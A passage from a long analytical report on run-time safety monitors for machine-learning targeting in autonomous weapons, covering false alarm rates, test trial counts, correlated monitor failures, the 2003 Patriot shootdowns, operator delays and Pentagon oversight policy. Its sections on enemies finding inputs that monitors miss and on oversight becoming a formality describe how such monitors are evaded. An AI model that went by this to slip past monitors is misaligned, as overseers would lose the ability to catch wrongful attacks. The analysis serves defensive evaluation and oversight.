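| The aircraft carries the software that was tested | Version number | Any unapproved version |

After a trigger, engineers either explain why the claim still holds or restrict the system's use until they fix the problem. The table gives each monitor a purpose that testers can check and shows which claims have no monitor. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy had not yet measured how well the resulting monitors work in operation. The first trigger also requires a lot of data. If the force expects 100 misses in a given period, the count will exceed 110 about 15% of the time by chance alone.

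In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024), Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues use safety analysis to set a monitor's thresholds. They add haze and blur to images of road signs and measure the sign classifier's accuracy at each combination of levels. In their example, the car drives normally if accuracy is above 70%, slows down between 40% and 70%, and stops driving itself below 40%. A second network learns to recognise from an image which range applies. A weapon would need much stricter limits, because a car that misreads a sign can often correct itself at the next one.

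### Why most alarms may be false

As with the classifier's alerts in a district with few launchers, even an accurate monitor's alarms are mostly false when the problem it looks for is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are shifted, and a monitor detects 95% of these with a false alarm rate of 5%. It raises 95 true alarms and, on the 9,900 ordinary inputs, 495 false ones. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are right. In general, if π is the share of inputs that are shifted, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

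πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If only one input in 1,000 were shifted, the share of alarms that are correct would fall to 2%. To make half the alarms correct in the original example, engineers would have to reduce the false alarm rate to about 1% without missing more shifts.

An alarm that is right 16% of the time can still be useful if the response takes little effort, such as taking another look at a vehicle, but it is a poor reason to abandon a mission. The absence of an alarm is more informative here, since only five of the 9,410 inputs without one are shifted. That number is low mostly because shifts are rare, and it would rise if they became common.

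### How many trials does a claim need?

If a monitor's true missed detection rate is p, the chance that it misses nothing in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To support a claim with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 shifted inputs, testers need about 3,000 trials without a miss. The 3 in 3,000 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If testers see one miss, they need about 4,750 trials in total.

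Every trial for missed detections must use a shifted input, because an ordinary input contains no shift to miss. If one input in 100 is shifted, testers would need about 300,000 inputs from normal operation to run 3,000 trials, unless they create the shifts themselves.

The trials must also be independent. At 15 images a second, 3,000 frames from one dust storm cover 200 seconds and are closer to a single trial than to 3,000. The German Aerospace Center's one flight with tape over a drone's lens was likewise about one trial of a lens fault. The exact upper bound on the miss rate after one success is 95%, so that flight alone provides very little evidence about how often the monitor would miss such a fault.

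Finally, the trials must come from the conditions of use. If only 30 of the 3,000 took place at dusk, the upper bound for dusk alone is about 10%. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, show how a test set can miss whole types of problem. A detector built for Europe may meet a Chinese road sign, which is outside its declared conditions. It may also meet a rare European sign that is within those conditions but has few examples in the training data, or a sign that it failed to learn even though the data included it. Testing only with Chinese signs would not show how the monitor handles the other two problems.

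Guerin and colleagues stress that their measures hold only for the model and conditions tested, so retraining the aircraft's classifier would also mean testing its monitor again.

At the strictest safety levels, testing alone can't establish the failure rate. Civil aviation aims for no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that with the same formula would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot measure the reliability of life-critical software, even when it includes backup versions.

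### What simulation can add

A simulator can produce thousands of dust storms in a day, record what every object really is, and repeat a scene exactly with the monitor switched off. These features made the pedestrian experiment possible and would let testers place the aircraft's launcher next to a crowded bus without endangering anyone.

But 3,000 simulated trials without a miss put an upper bound on the missed detection rate only in the simulator. Vardal and colleagues apply haze evenly across the image, whereas real dust may hide one vehicle and leave the next clear. The runway researchers excluded the real footage in their test set because their network had learned only from synthetic images, so their results don't show how well the monitors would work with a real camera.

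Testers can check a simulator by flying the aircraft in some real conditions, simulating the same flights and comparing the monitor's scores. If the scores agree closely in dust, other dust simulations become more credible, but not simulations of snow. Simulation may be most useful for finding failures. If the monitor misses a shift in the simulator, testers can try to reproduce the miss outdoors. A confirmed miss is strong evidence that the monitor is flawed, even if the simulator is inaccurate.

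### When two safeguards fail together

One response to a high missed detection rate is to add a second monitor. The chance that both miss a problem is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If two monitors each miss 1% of problems and their failures are independent, 0.01% of problems will get past both, or one in 10,000. If the second monitor instead misses half of the problems the first misses, 0.5% will get past both, or one in 200. That is 50 times the rate for independent failures, even though each monitor, tested alone, still misses 1%.

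The best-known test of this assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. Each version read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

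Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. A program from California failed on all 323 inputs where one program from Virginia failed, though less than one shared failure would be expected by chance.

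About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Another possibility is that testing removes unusual mistakes more readily than common ones.

The experiment was limited to programs of at most about 1,000 lines, written by students who mostly had little professional experience. The researchers also counted a program as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong. Most of these results were intermediate steps, so programs that failed together didn't necessarily make the same wrong launch decision. Knight and Leveson say that the finding may not extend to other programs and that multiple versions can still help. Supporters of the method criticised the study,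 and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The result is still a good reason not to assume independence without evidence.

The question is topical again because language models make extra versions of a program easy to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. Because versions from the same model effectively have one author, they may well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students.

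Monitors can share faults in other ways. Two monitors that use the same camera will both lose the view when mud covers it. Two monitors trained on the same images may both classify a new camouflage pattern as ordinary ground. If the flight planner and the boundary monitor depend on one satellite receiver, jamming can cause errors in both.

Giving monitors different information seems more promising than having different programmers write them. In the runway experiment, one monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude, another the general appearance of the image, and the third the network's internal activations. Each missed between 77% and 80% of the network's errors. If they had failed independently, 49% of the errors would have got past all three. The actual figure was 52%, so their failures were close to independent. However, the monitors were weak and were tested on one set of synthetic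 images.

Testers can measure how much two monitors' misses overlap by running both on the same shifted inputs and counting the cases both miss. Supporting a claim that the joint miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a joint miss. Multiplying the monitors' separate miss rates would take far fewer trials, but it assumes that their misses are independent, which the test is meant to establish.

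### One model in many aircraft

A fleet that uses one model has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose 20 aircraft each have a 1% chance of missing a new camouflage pattern. If their failures were independent, there would be an 18% chance that at least one aircraft missed it, and almost no chance that all 20 did. If they all have the same monitor and see the pattern under similar conditions, the chance that all 20 miss it may be close to 1%. The average number of misses is 0.2 in both cases, so a fleet-wide average doesn't show the risk of many wrongful attacks on one day.

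Flying more aircraft also adds flight hours faster than it adds evidence. Twenty identical aircraft that cross the same desert on the same morning provide far fewer than 20 independent trials. When aircraft share a model, though, engineers who find a fault in one know to look for it in the others. Giving part of the fleet a different monitor would reduce the risk that all the monitors fail in the same way, but each version would need its own tests.

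### An enemy who chooses the inputs

An enemy can search for inputs that a monitor misses and use them repeatedly, whereas natural changes such as dust occur regardless of the monitor's weaknesses. If a monitor misses 1% of natural shifts, an enemy who finds one reliable example from that 1% may deceive it nearly every time. The 3/n bound doesn't cover such attacks, because the enemy changes the conditions of use in response to the monitor.

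Deliberate changes can also be harder to recognise. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* notes that some inputs mislead a network because of changes that people can't see. It classes these as errors on familiar data, so a monitor that checks only for unfamiliar images may miss them. Adding random noise and fog to a test set is therefore a poor test of whether a monitor can detect an opponent's changes.

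A force can ask an independent team to try to deceive the monitor. The result depends on the team's skill, time and knowledge of the system, so the force should report these alongside the number of successes. If the team fails in two weeks, that provides some reassurance about an enemy with similar resources, but much less about one that can study a captured aircraft for a year. If the fleet shares a model, a single method of deception may work against every aircraft.

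Testers should also keep results for natural and deliberate changes separate. Suppose a monitor detects all 2,980 natural changes but misses 15 of the 20 that a test team made to deceive it. The combined miss rate is only 0.5%, even though the monitor missed 75% of the deliberate changes.

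## Can a human operator act on a warning in time?

Even a monitor that passes every test prevents harm only if something responds to its alarm before the weapon strikes. If a person has to respond, the alarm has to reach the operator, the operator has to understand it, and the operator's command has to take effect in time.

### Adding up the delays

The time to spare is

t = d/v − (detection + sending + understanding + decision + effect)

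where d is the distance to the last point at which a command can still work, v is the speed, and the terms in brackets are delays. Suppose the uncrewed aircraft flies into dust one kilometre from a vehicle it is about to attack. At 50 metres a second, it will reach the vehicle in 20 seconds. With invented figures for the delays, the time runs down like this:

| Step | Seconds used | Seconds left |
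|---|---|---|
| The monitor fills a window of 25 images and raises an alarm | 1.7 | 18.3 |
| The alarm reaches the operator by satellite | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| The operator notices it, opens the video and understands the problem | 10.0 | 7.3 |
| The operator decides to stop the attack | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| The command travels back and blocks the weapon | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The operator succeeds with 1.8 seconds to spare, but only if the command still works at the last moment. An aircraft that releases its weapon 200 metres before the target does so after 16 seconds, so the command arrives 2.2 seconds late. The cumulative sum monitor described earlier has a delay of about 48 seconds, which is longer than the total time available in either case.

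People's response times also vary. If the total delay averages 18.2 seconds with a standard deviation of five, and follows a normal distribution, the operator will miss a 20-second deadline 36% of the time. For the operator to respond in time in 99% of cases, the deadline would have to be about 30 seconds, so the problem would have to appear 1.5 kilometres from the target.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

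Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on air defence for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the attack goes ahead if the operator runs out of time.

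During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw a symbol showing such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

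The crew had followed their rules of engagement, as *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the US investigation also found. The British inquiry identified problems in almost everything around them:

- The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the known Iraqi threat, and the Tornado's descent happened to fit them.
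- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms.
- Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.
- Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
- The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

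The inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Requiring a classification to persist for some seconds before firing might have saved the aircraft, but it would have given a real missile more time to hit the battery. Simple equipment monitors look like the better remedy. Procedures existed for flying with a failed IFF, but the Tornado's crew had no reason to use them because they didn't know about the fault. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and a check of every aircraft's IFF after take-off. An alarm in the Patriot battery for missing codes would have been just as simple.

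The next day, an American F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery south of Najaf after the battery's radar locked onto the jet, AP reported. The missile damaged the radar but caused no American casualties.

According to Hawley, after the Tornado's loss commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so batteries kept their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare the launchers, but in automatic mode the first available one fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

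The official account differs from Hawley's. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war. According to the summary, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and their matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". The command centre then ordered the launch of two interceptors. Hawley attributes the missile report to electromagnetic interference. He believes no missile existed and the interceptor's own seeker found the jet by bad luck.

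The choice of monitor depends on which account is right. If Hawley is right, an on-screen warning that ready launchers would fire immediately might have prevented the accident. If Central Command is right, the officers intended to fire, so they needed independent evidence about the target. The second battery seemed to provide that evidence, but it was also a Patriot and made the same mistake.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed all three incidents. It cautioned that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks and suited poorly to a war with nine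 engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties. Patriot's two mistakes amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, but by Hawley's count they made up nearly a fifth of its 11 engagements.

Similar equipment problems contributed to a shootdown in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew ejected, and the other narrowly missed. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that IFF and the data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks, but the cruiser's crew believed both were working. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us," but the strike group's watch officer did not give the order to cease fire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Both launches took place within about a minute, so even a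 prompt order might have come too late. A status monitor that had shown the crew earlier which systems had failed would have been more useful than any alarm after the launch.

### Attention and workload

In 2004, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay highly alert while nothing happens, and he reports that long periods of success make them complacent. They may develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They may also lose situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what is going on, and then need time to rebuild it.

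Endsley and Kiris tested this in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995). They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored knowledge, and then made it fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, most likely because people had switched from actively processing information to passively receiving it. The same effect would mean that the aircraft's operator needs more than the ten seconds allowed for understanding an alarm, which is already the largest delay in the table.

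Pooled results from 18 experiments show a similar trade-off. The analysts ranked the systems in each experiment by how much they automated, then compared that ranking with people's results using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.51 for routine performance, so more automation generally helped. It was −0.34 for performance after a failure, when people had to do the task by hand, and −0.29 for situation awareness, so more automation generally made both worse. This harm was most likely when the automation selected actions rather than only analysing information, as autonomous weapons do by definition.

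Tau measures how consistent an effect is, so these figures can't be converted into seconds of delay. Jamieson and Skraaning also argue that the mix of 18 studies doesn't support applying the results to complex work. One of the studies, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested only 30 people on a simulated control task. The objection is reasonable and applies here, because supervising armed aircraft in a war is complex work. But Patriot crews also did complex work, and their experience is consistent with the studies' results.

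*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compared full automation with partial automation, in which the computer found and identified the target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation, and the paper recommends leaving the final release to the pilot. This somewhat supports giving the uncrewed aircraft's operator a regular part in each attack, although faster responses don't show that the operator would approve the right targets. All of these experiments date from 2014 or earlier, so they didn't test people working with current targeting networks.

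Supervising several aircraft adds a further delay, because an alarm may have to wait while the operator deals with another. If alarms arrive at random and each takes s seconds to handle, the average wait is

W = ρs / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of the operator's time that alarms take up. Suppose each aircraft raises 14 alarms in a 40-minute flight, the figure calculated earlier for a test with a 1% false alarm rate, and each alarm takes 15 seconds. With four aircraft, the operator is busy 35% of the time and an alarm waits four seconds on average. With eight, the operator is busy 70% of the time and the average wait is 17.5 seconds, nearly the whole 20 seconds available. Twice as many aircraft make the wait more than four times as long.

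A dust storm would set off alarms from several aircraft at once, leaving an operator less time for each. Sorting alarms by time to weapon release would help operators handle the most urgent ones first. A stricter threshold would also help by reducing the number of alarms, but it would miss more problems. When real problems are rare, most alarms may be false, and operators may learn to dismiss alarms quickly, even real ones.

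### When the link fails

A remote operator can't act on a warning without a working link to the aircraft. Jamming drowns out a signal at the receiver, so an enemy near the target may block commands to the aircraft while its video still reaches the ground. The operator would then watch the aircraft attack an aid convoy, for example, and be unable to stop it. If the enemy instead blocks the signal from the aircraft, the operator receives no alarms and can't tell from the silence whether all is well or the link is down.

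Engineers can resolve this ambiguity with a heartbeat, a short message sent at regular intervals. Suppose the ground station sends one every second and the aircraft treats the link as lost after three consecutive missing messages. If ordinary interference randomly blocks one message in ten, the aircraft will raise a false alarm about twice in a 40-minute flight, even without jamming. Waiting for five missing messages reduces false alarms to about one in 46 flights, but the aircraft flies 250 metres in those five seconds before it reacts.

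Designers must also decide what the aircraft does next. It could "hold", which means waiting without firing, or "abort", which means disarming the weapon and ending the flight at a chosen empty spot.

| Default | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Jamming doesn't protect the target | Nobody can correct a mistake |
| Hold | The operator can resume control if the link returns | Fuel runs out, and a circling aircraft is exposed |
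| Return | The force keeps the aircraft and its recordings | It needs navigation, and friendly forces may fire on it |
| Abort | The weapon is least likely to hit the wrong target | The force loses the aircraft, and any jammer can cause this |

Returning is risky. The Tornado was flying home and not answering IFF queries when the Patriot crew fired. An aircraft that returns after losing its link would need a safe corridor agreed in advance, which the Defense Science Board also recommended for crewed aircraft.

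The choice between continuing and holding depends on how reliable the target labels are. If p is the chance that a label is right, B is the benefit of a correct attack and H is the harm of a wrongful one, continuing is better than holding when

pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H/(B + H)

If a commander considers a wrongful attack ten times as bad as a correct attack is good, p must be above 91%. The classifier in the first section's example would meet that threshold on a test range, where 98% of its alerts were right, but not in a district with few launchers, where only half were right. An enemy who jams the link may also be using decoys, which would lower p further.

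For the uncrewed aircraft, holding for a few minutes and then returning seems the best default. The aircraft could also require fresh permission from the operator shortly before each release, so that a jammed link or a slow operator would prevent an attack instead of allowing one. But the enemy could then easily protect launchers by jamming the link, so a commander might prefer to let the aircraft continue against a fixed target that people have already identified.

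### A real check or a formal approval

In response to the Patriot incidents, the Defense Science Board recommended a protocol with more operator oversight of major actions, which would need new software, displays and training. The argument for this is that people can bring in information the machine lacks. For example, the RAF inquiry thought that a better picture of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without a working IFF.

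Hawley doubts that human oversight works as well as its supporters assume. He writes that developers and users claim to have a human in control when they have little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. After 2003, the Army added oversight to Patriot's firing decisions and taught operators how to question its classifications, but he reports that similar errors still occur in operational tests, particularly when events don't follow the script.

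More human control can also make a weapon useless. After the second shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its permission for every shot, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, and Hawley says the decision took Patriot "out of the fight". Luckily, no more missiles came. He accepts that defending against a large missile attack requires a high level of automation, since operators who tried to judge each target could be overwhelmed.

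The two positions disagree about something that a force could measure. The share of wrongful attacks that an operator stops is roughly

P(alarm) × P(in time) × P(right decision)

where each probability assumes that the step before it succeeded. If the monitor raises an alarm for 90% of wrongful attacks, the operator is in time for 64% of those, as in the earlier example, and then decides correctly 70% of the time, the operator stops about 40%. In exercises, testers could insert wrong targets and compare how often operators approve them with how often they approve correct ones. If operators approve 98% of correct targets and 95% of wrong ones, their approval is close to a formality.

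Supervision is most likely to be a real check when the operator has minutes to act, watches few aircraft, and has information beyond the machine's label. It also helps if holding fire does little harm. An operator who watches one aircraft approach a launcher in a farmyard could meet these conditions. The crew of a ship whose Phalanx gun is firing at a salvo of missiles could not meet them, even with an approval button. In that case, the useful human decisions come earlier, when the crew chooses whether to switch on automatic mode and planners route friendly aircraft away from the gun.

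## Who requires monitoring after fielding, and is it done?

The crew that decides whether to switch on a gun's automatic mode needs to know how well the gun works now, not only how it performed on a test range years ago. In the United States, the requirement to monitor this comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

### What the directive requires before and after fielding

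Most of the Department of Defense's directive is about testing. Developers have to verify a weapon's hardware and software, then test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The results should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected. The directive gives no figure for this confidence, so it doesn't establish how many trials are enough.

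After the first operational test, developers must test any further change to the weapon to confirm that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Retraining the uncrewed aircraft's classifier on desert images would clearly count as a change, but it is less clear whether an agent's growing memory would. If a new version has substantially different algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures, three senior officials must approve it again. The directive doesn't define "substantially", and a programme office that wants to avoid another review has a reason to read the word narrowly.

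During the attack itself, a weapon must complete each engagement within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The aircraft with the 40-minute limit would need permission to attack in minute 41, and if jamming had cut the link, it would have to stop. An onboard clock and position check are enough to enforce these limits. But the requirement also covers "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". If a commander made clear daylight a condition, the aircraft would, on a plain reading, also have to stop in a dust storm. To detect the storm it would need an image monitor, which is much less dependable than a clock.

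Far less of the text covers the duty to monitor a fielded weapon. The service that owns the weapon must "provide for monitoring" to identify when changes in its design or surroundings call for more testing. Before fielding, senior officials also check that a "monitoring regime is in place" for changes in surroundings, data inputs and use. Neither provision requires an alarm during a mission. A service could probably comply by having an analyst read incident reports twice a year, which would be too late to prevent harm during a mission.

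| Duty | When it applies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic testing | Before fielding | How many trials are enough |
| Retesting | After a change to the system | Whether an agent's new memories count as a change |
| Limits on time and area | During each engagement | How the weapon detects that it has passed a limit |
| Monitoring for changed conditions | After fielding | What to measure, how often, and when to act |
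| Senior check of the monitoring regime | Before fielding | Whether anyone keeps the regime going |

The senior review also has wide exemptions. Semi-autonomous weapons and supervised defensive systems like Phalanx don't need it, though their owners still have the ordinary duty to monitor them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it for other weapons in cases of urgent military need. The directive is least likely to cover the software whose objective is hardest to check. It doesn't cover Agent Network, which isn't a weapon system, or the Army's planned agents for attacking computer networks, because it excludes cyberspace capabilities.

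Outsiders can't easily tell how often the senior review happens. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the Congressional Research Service reported in 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through it. In January 2023, a Pentagon official told civil society groups at a briefing that he couldn't comment on individual systems.

### An overdue revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the memorandum mentioned in the first section, which gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, describes the memorandum's wider purpose as getting the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, though it may have finished one without releasing it.

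A revision aimed at speed could shorten the senior reviews or narrow the list of weapons that need them. Dropping the duty to monitor would save little time, because most monitoring happens after fielding. A force that tests less before fielding also has more to learn from the weapon in use.

### The October 2026 review

On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the Pentagon's "responsible AI" programme. The review does not examine compliance with Directive 3000.09. A 2021 memorandum set out the programme's six tenets, and the programme has 64 lines of effort for putting them into practice. By February 2026 the department had reported 378 uses of AI, from sorting imagery to recognising targets.

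GAO surveyed 10 parts of the department about one project each. Three of the 10 officials said they "don't know" whether anyone will continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story. Four said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) describes the four answers more strongly, as meaning that no requirement matched the tenets, but a project could fall short on one tenet and meet the other five.

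Monitoring may continue even when an official doesn't know whether it will. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage and that most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Even for an autonomous weapon, this uncertainty would not breach the directive, which requires a monitoring regime only before fielding. It is still a poor sign, because engineers who want to record a network's activations, or store every image that led to an attack, have to allow for this when they choose the computer and the radio link, and adding it later may mean a redesign.

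A sample of 10 can show that a problem exists but is too small to estimate closely how common it is. If GAO had drawn the projects at random, three out of 10 would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true share between 7% and 65%, or about 25 to 250 of the 378 projects. But GAO chose the projects, and the 10 include tools that aren't weapons, so the uncertainty is even greater than this range. The survey also recorded what officials believed about their projects and did not test whether any monitor works.

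The tenets have limited force. They encourage "real-time monitoring", which goes further than the directive, but Czyz stressed that they come from a memo and not a department instruction. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Responsible AI Division, which promotes the tenets, had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 lines of effort were incomplete in April. The council where different parts of the department discuss these problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during the gap.

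GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, KJZZ reports. Officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation. In a January speech, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". GAO counters that responsible practices speed adoption because soldiers more readily use a system they trust. Neither offers much evidence. Hegseth's argument is more plausible for long reviews before fielding than for monitoring, which runs while the weapon is already in use.

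### Testers and a new command

The directive relies heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees realistic testing across the services. The office sets the standards for collecting data after fielding, and the directive provides for data collection after the first operational test "as directed by" the office. If the office has too few people to give that direction, the data may not be collected.

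In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, and to end its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. The office issued six rounds of dismissal notices before a government-wide pause that November, and its staffing has since partly recovered. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) adds that, under the May order, the office also had to give up any function that the law doesn't require. The law does require it to approve operational test plans for major programmes. It's less clear whether the office could still set standards for data from weapons already in the field, though its broad legal authority to make test policy might cover this.

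The case for reforming testing has some merit. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major weapon programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, and programmes often attribute delays to problems found in testing. Slow testing is a poor fit for learned software. If engineers could retrain the aircraft's classifier on desert images in a week but needed a year to test the result, the force would spend that year flying the version that fails in the desert. GAO recommends repeated tests throughout development, with continuing feedback from users, and found that these practices are largely missing from the policies for the types of programme that account for most weapons spending. In November 2025 the Pentagon ordered a more adaptable approach to testing, but also less oversight of it. The new approach would help monitoring, but reducing oversight removes people who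 might notice if nobody is doing it.

Much of the responsibility may soon move to a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that aims for initial operations by 1 October 2027 and a nominee for commander by 7 January. The command's mission in the memo is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, with no mention of monitoring.

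The command is still a plan. The president can create it under existing law, but some of the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate bill would set up a similar command with authority over its own operational tests. The same organisation would then have to field drones quickly and judge whether they are ready. The services already run their own tests, but this arrangement would make the independent test office more important just as that office has shrunk. But one command could also collect data from every fleet, so it might spot a pattern when a fault appears once in each of five units, even if each unit would have put it down to bad luck.

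### Who can see the data?

The armed force that flies the uncrewed aircraft has the first claim on its recordings. The directive requires that technologies and data sources be "auditable by" relevant personnel and that operators get clear feedback on the system's status. In practice, access depends on what the aircraft stores, how much it can transmit, and whether it comes back. If a weapon destroys itself on impact, the only data available is what it transmitted beforehand.

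The supplier often knows the software best but may see none of this data. An engineer who built the classifier could probably tell from a few hundred images that dust was causing the misses. Those images may be secret, and they would show an enemy where the classifier is weak. Withholding them from the supplier protects that information but slows the repair. If the supplier does see them, it has a conflict of interest, because it would be helping to judge its own product. One sensible arrangement might be for military testers to receive the full recordings and pass selected cases to the supplier under security controls.

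Contracts have to settle the buyer's right to a model's internal signals before delivery, when the buyer can still choose another supplier. In a separate review, GAO examined 13 AI purchases by four agencies, including the Pentagon. It found that the Pentagon's internal policies bar the department from collecting lessons learned from purchases, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. A team that discovers too late that it has no right to those signals therefore has no regular way to warn the next team.

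The Pentagon has written firmer terms for AI tools that write software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes the rules, which have been in force since 8 September 2026. Suppliers must guarantee not to share government data or use it to train models outside the department, and they must let designated authorities audit and monitor how people use the tools. Development teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use. These rules cover programming, not the behaviour of weapons, but similar terms would suit a targeting network. The version record would be particularly useful, because without it nobody can tell which aircraft carry a faulty model.

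The Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, disputed a different kind of supplier control: limits on how the military may use a model. GAO notes that the department's January 2026 strategy calls for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. In February, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models weren't reliable enough to attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon held that a supplier shouldn't decide how the military lawfully uses a product. It labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

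A usage policy is a weak substitute for monitoring. A company that can't see how a customer uses its model on a classified network can't check whether the customer follows the policy or whether the model has become less accurate. But if the company could see everything and switch the model off, the model might stop in the middle of a mission. Neither a contract nor a policy can settle the claim about reliability. That requires testing a particular model in a particular weapon, and the supplier, the buyer and independent testers would all have reason to want the results.

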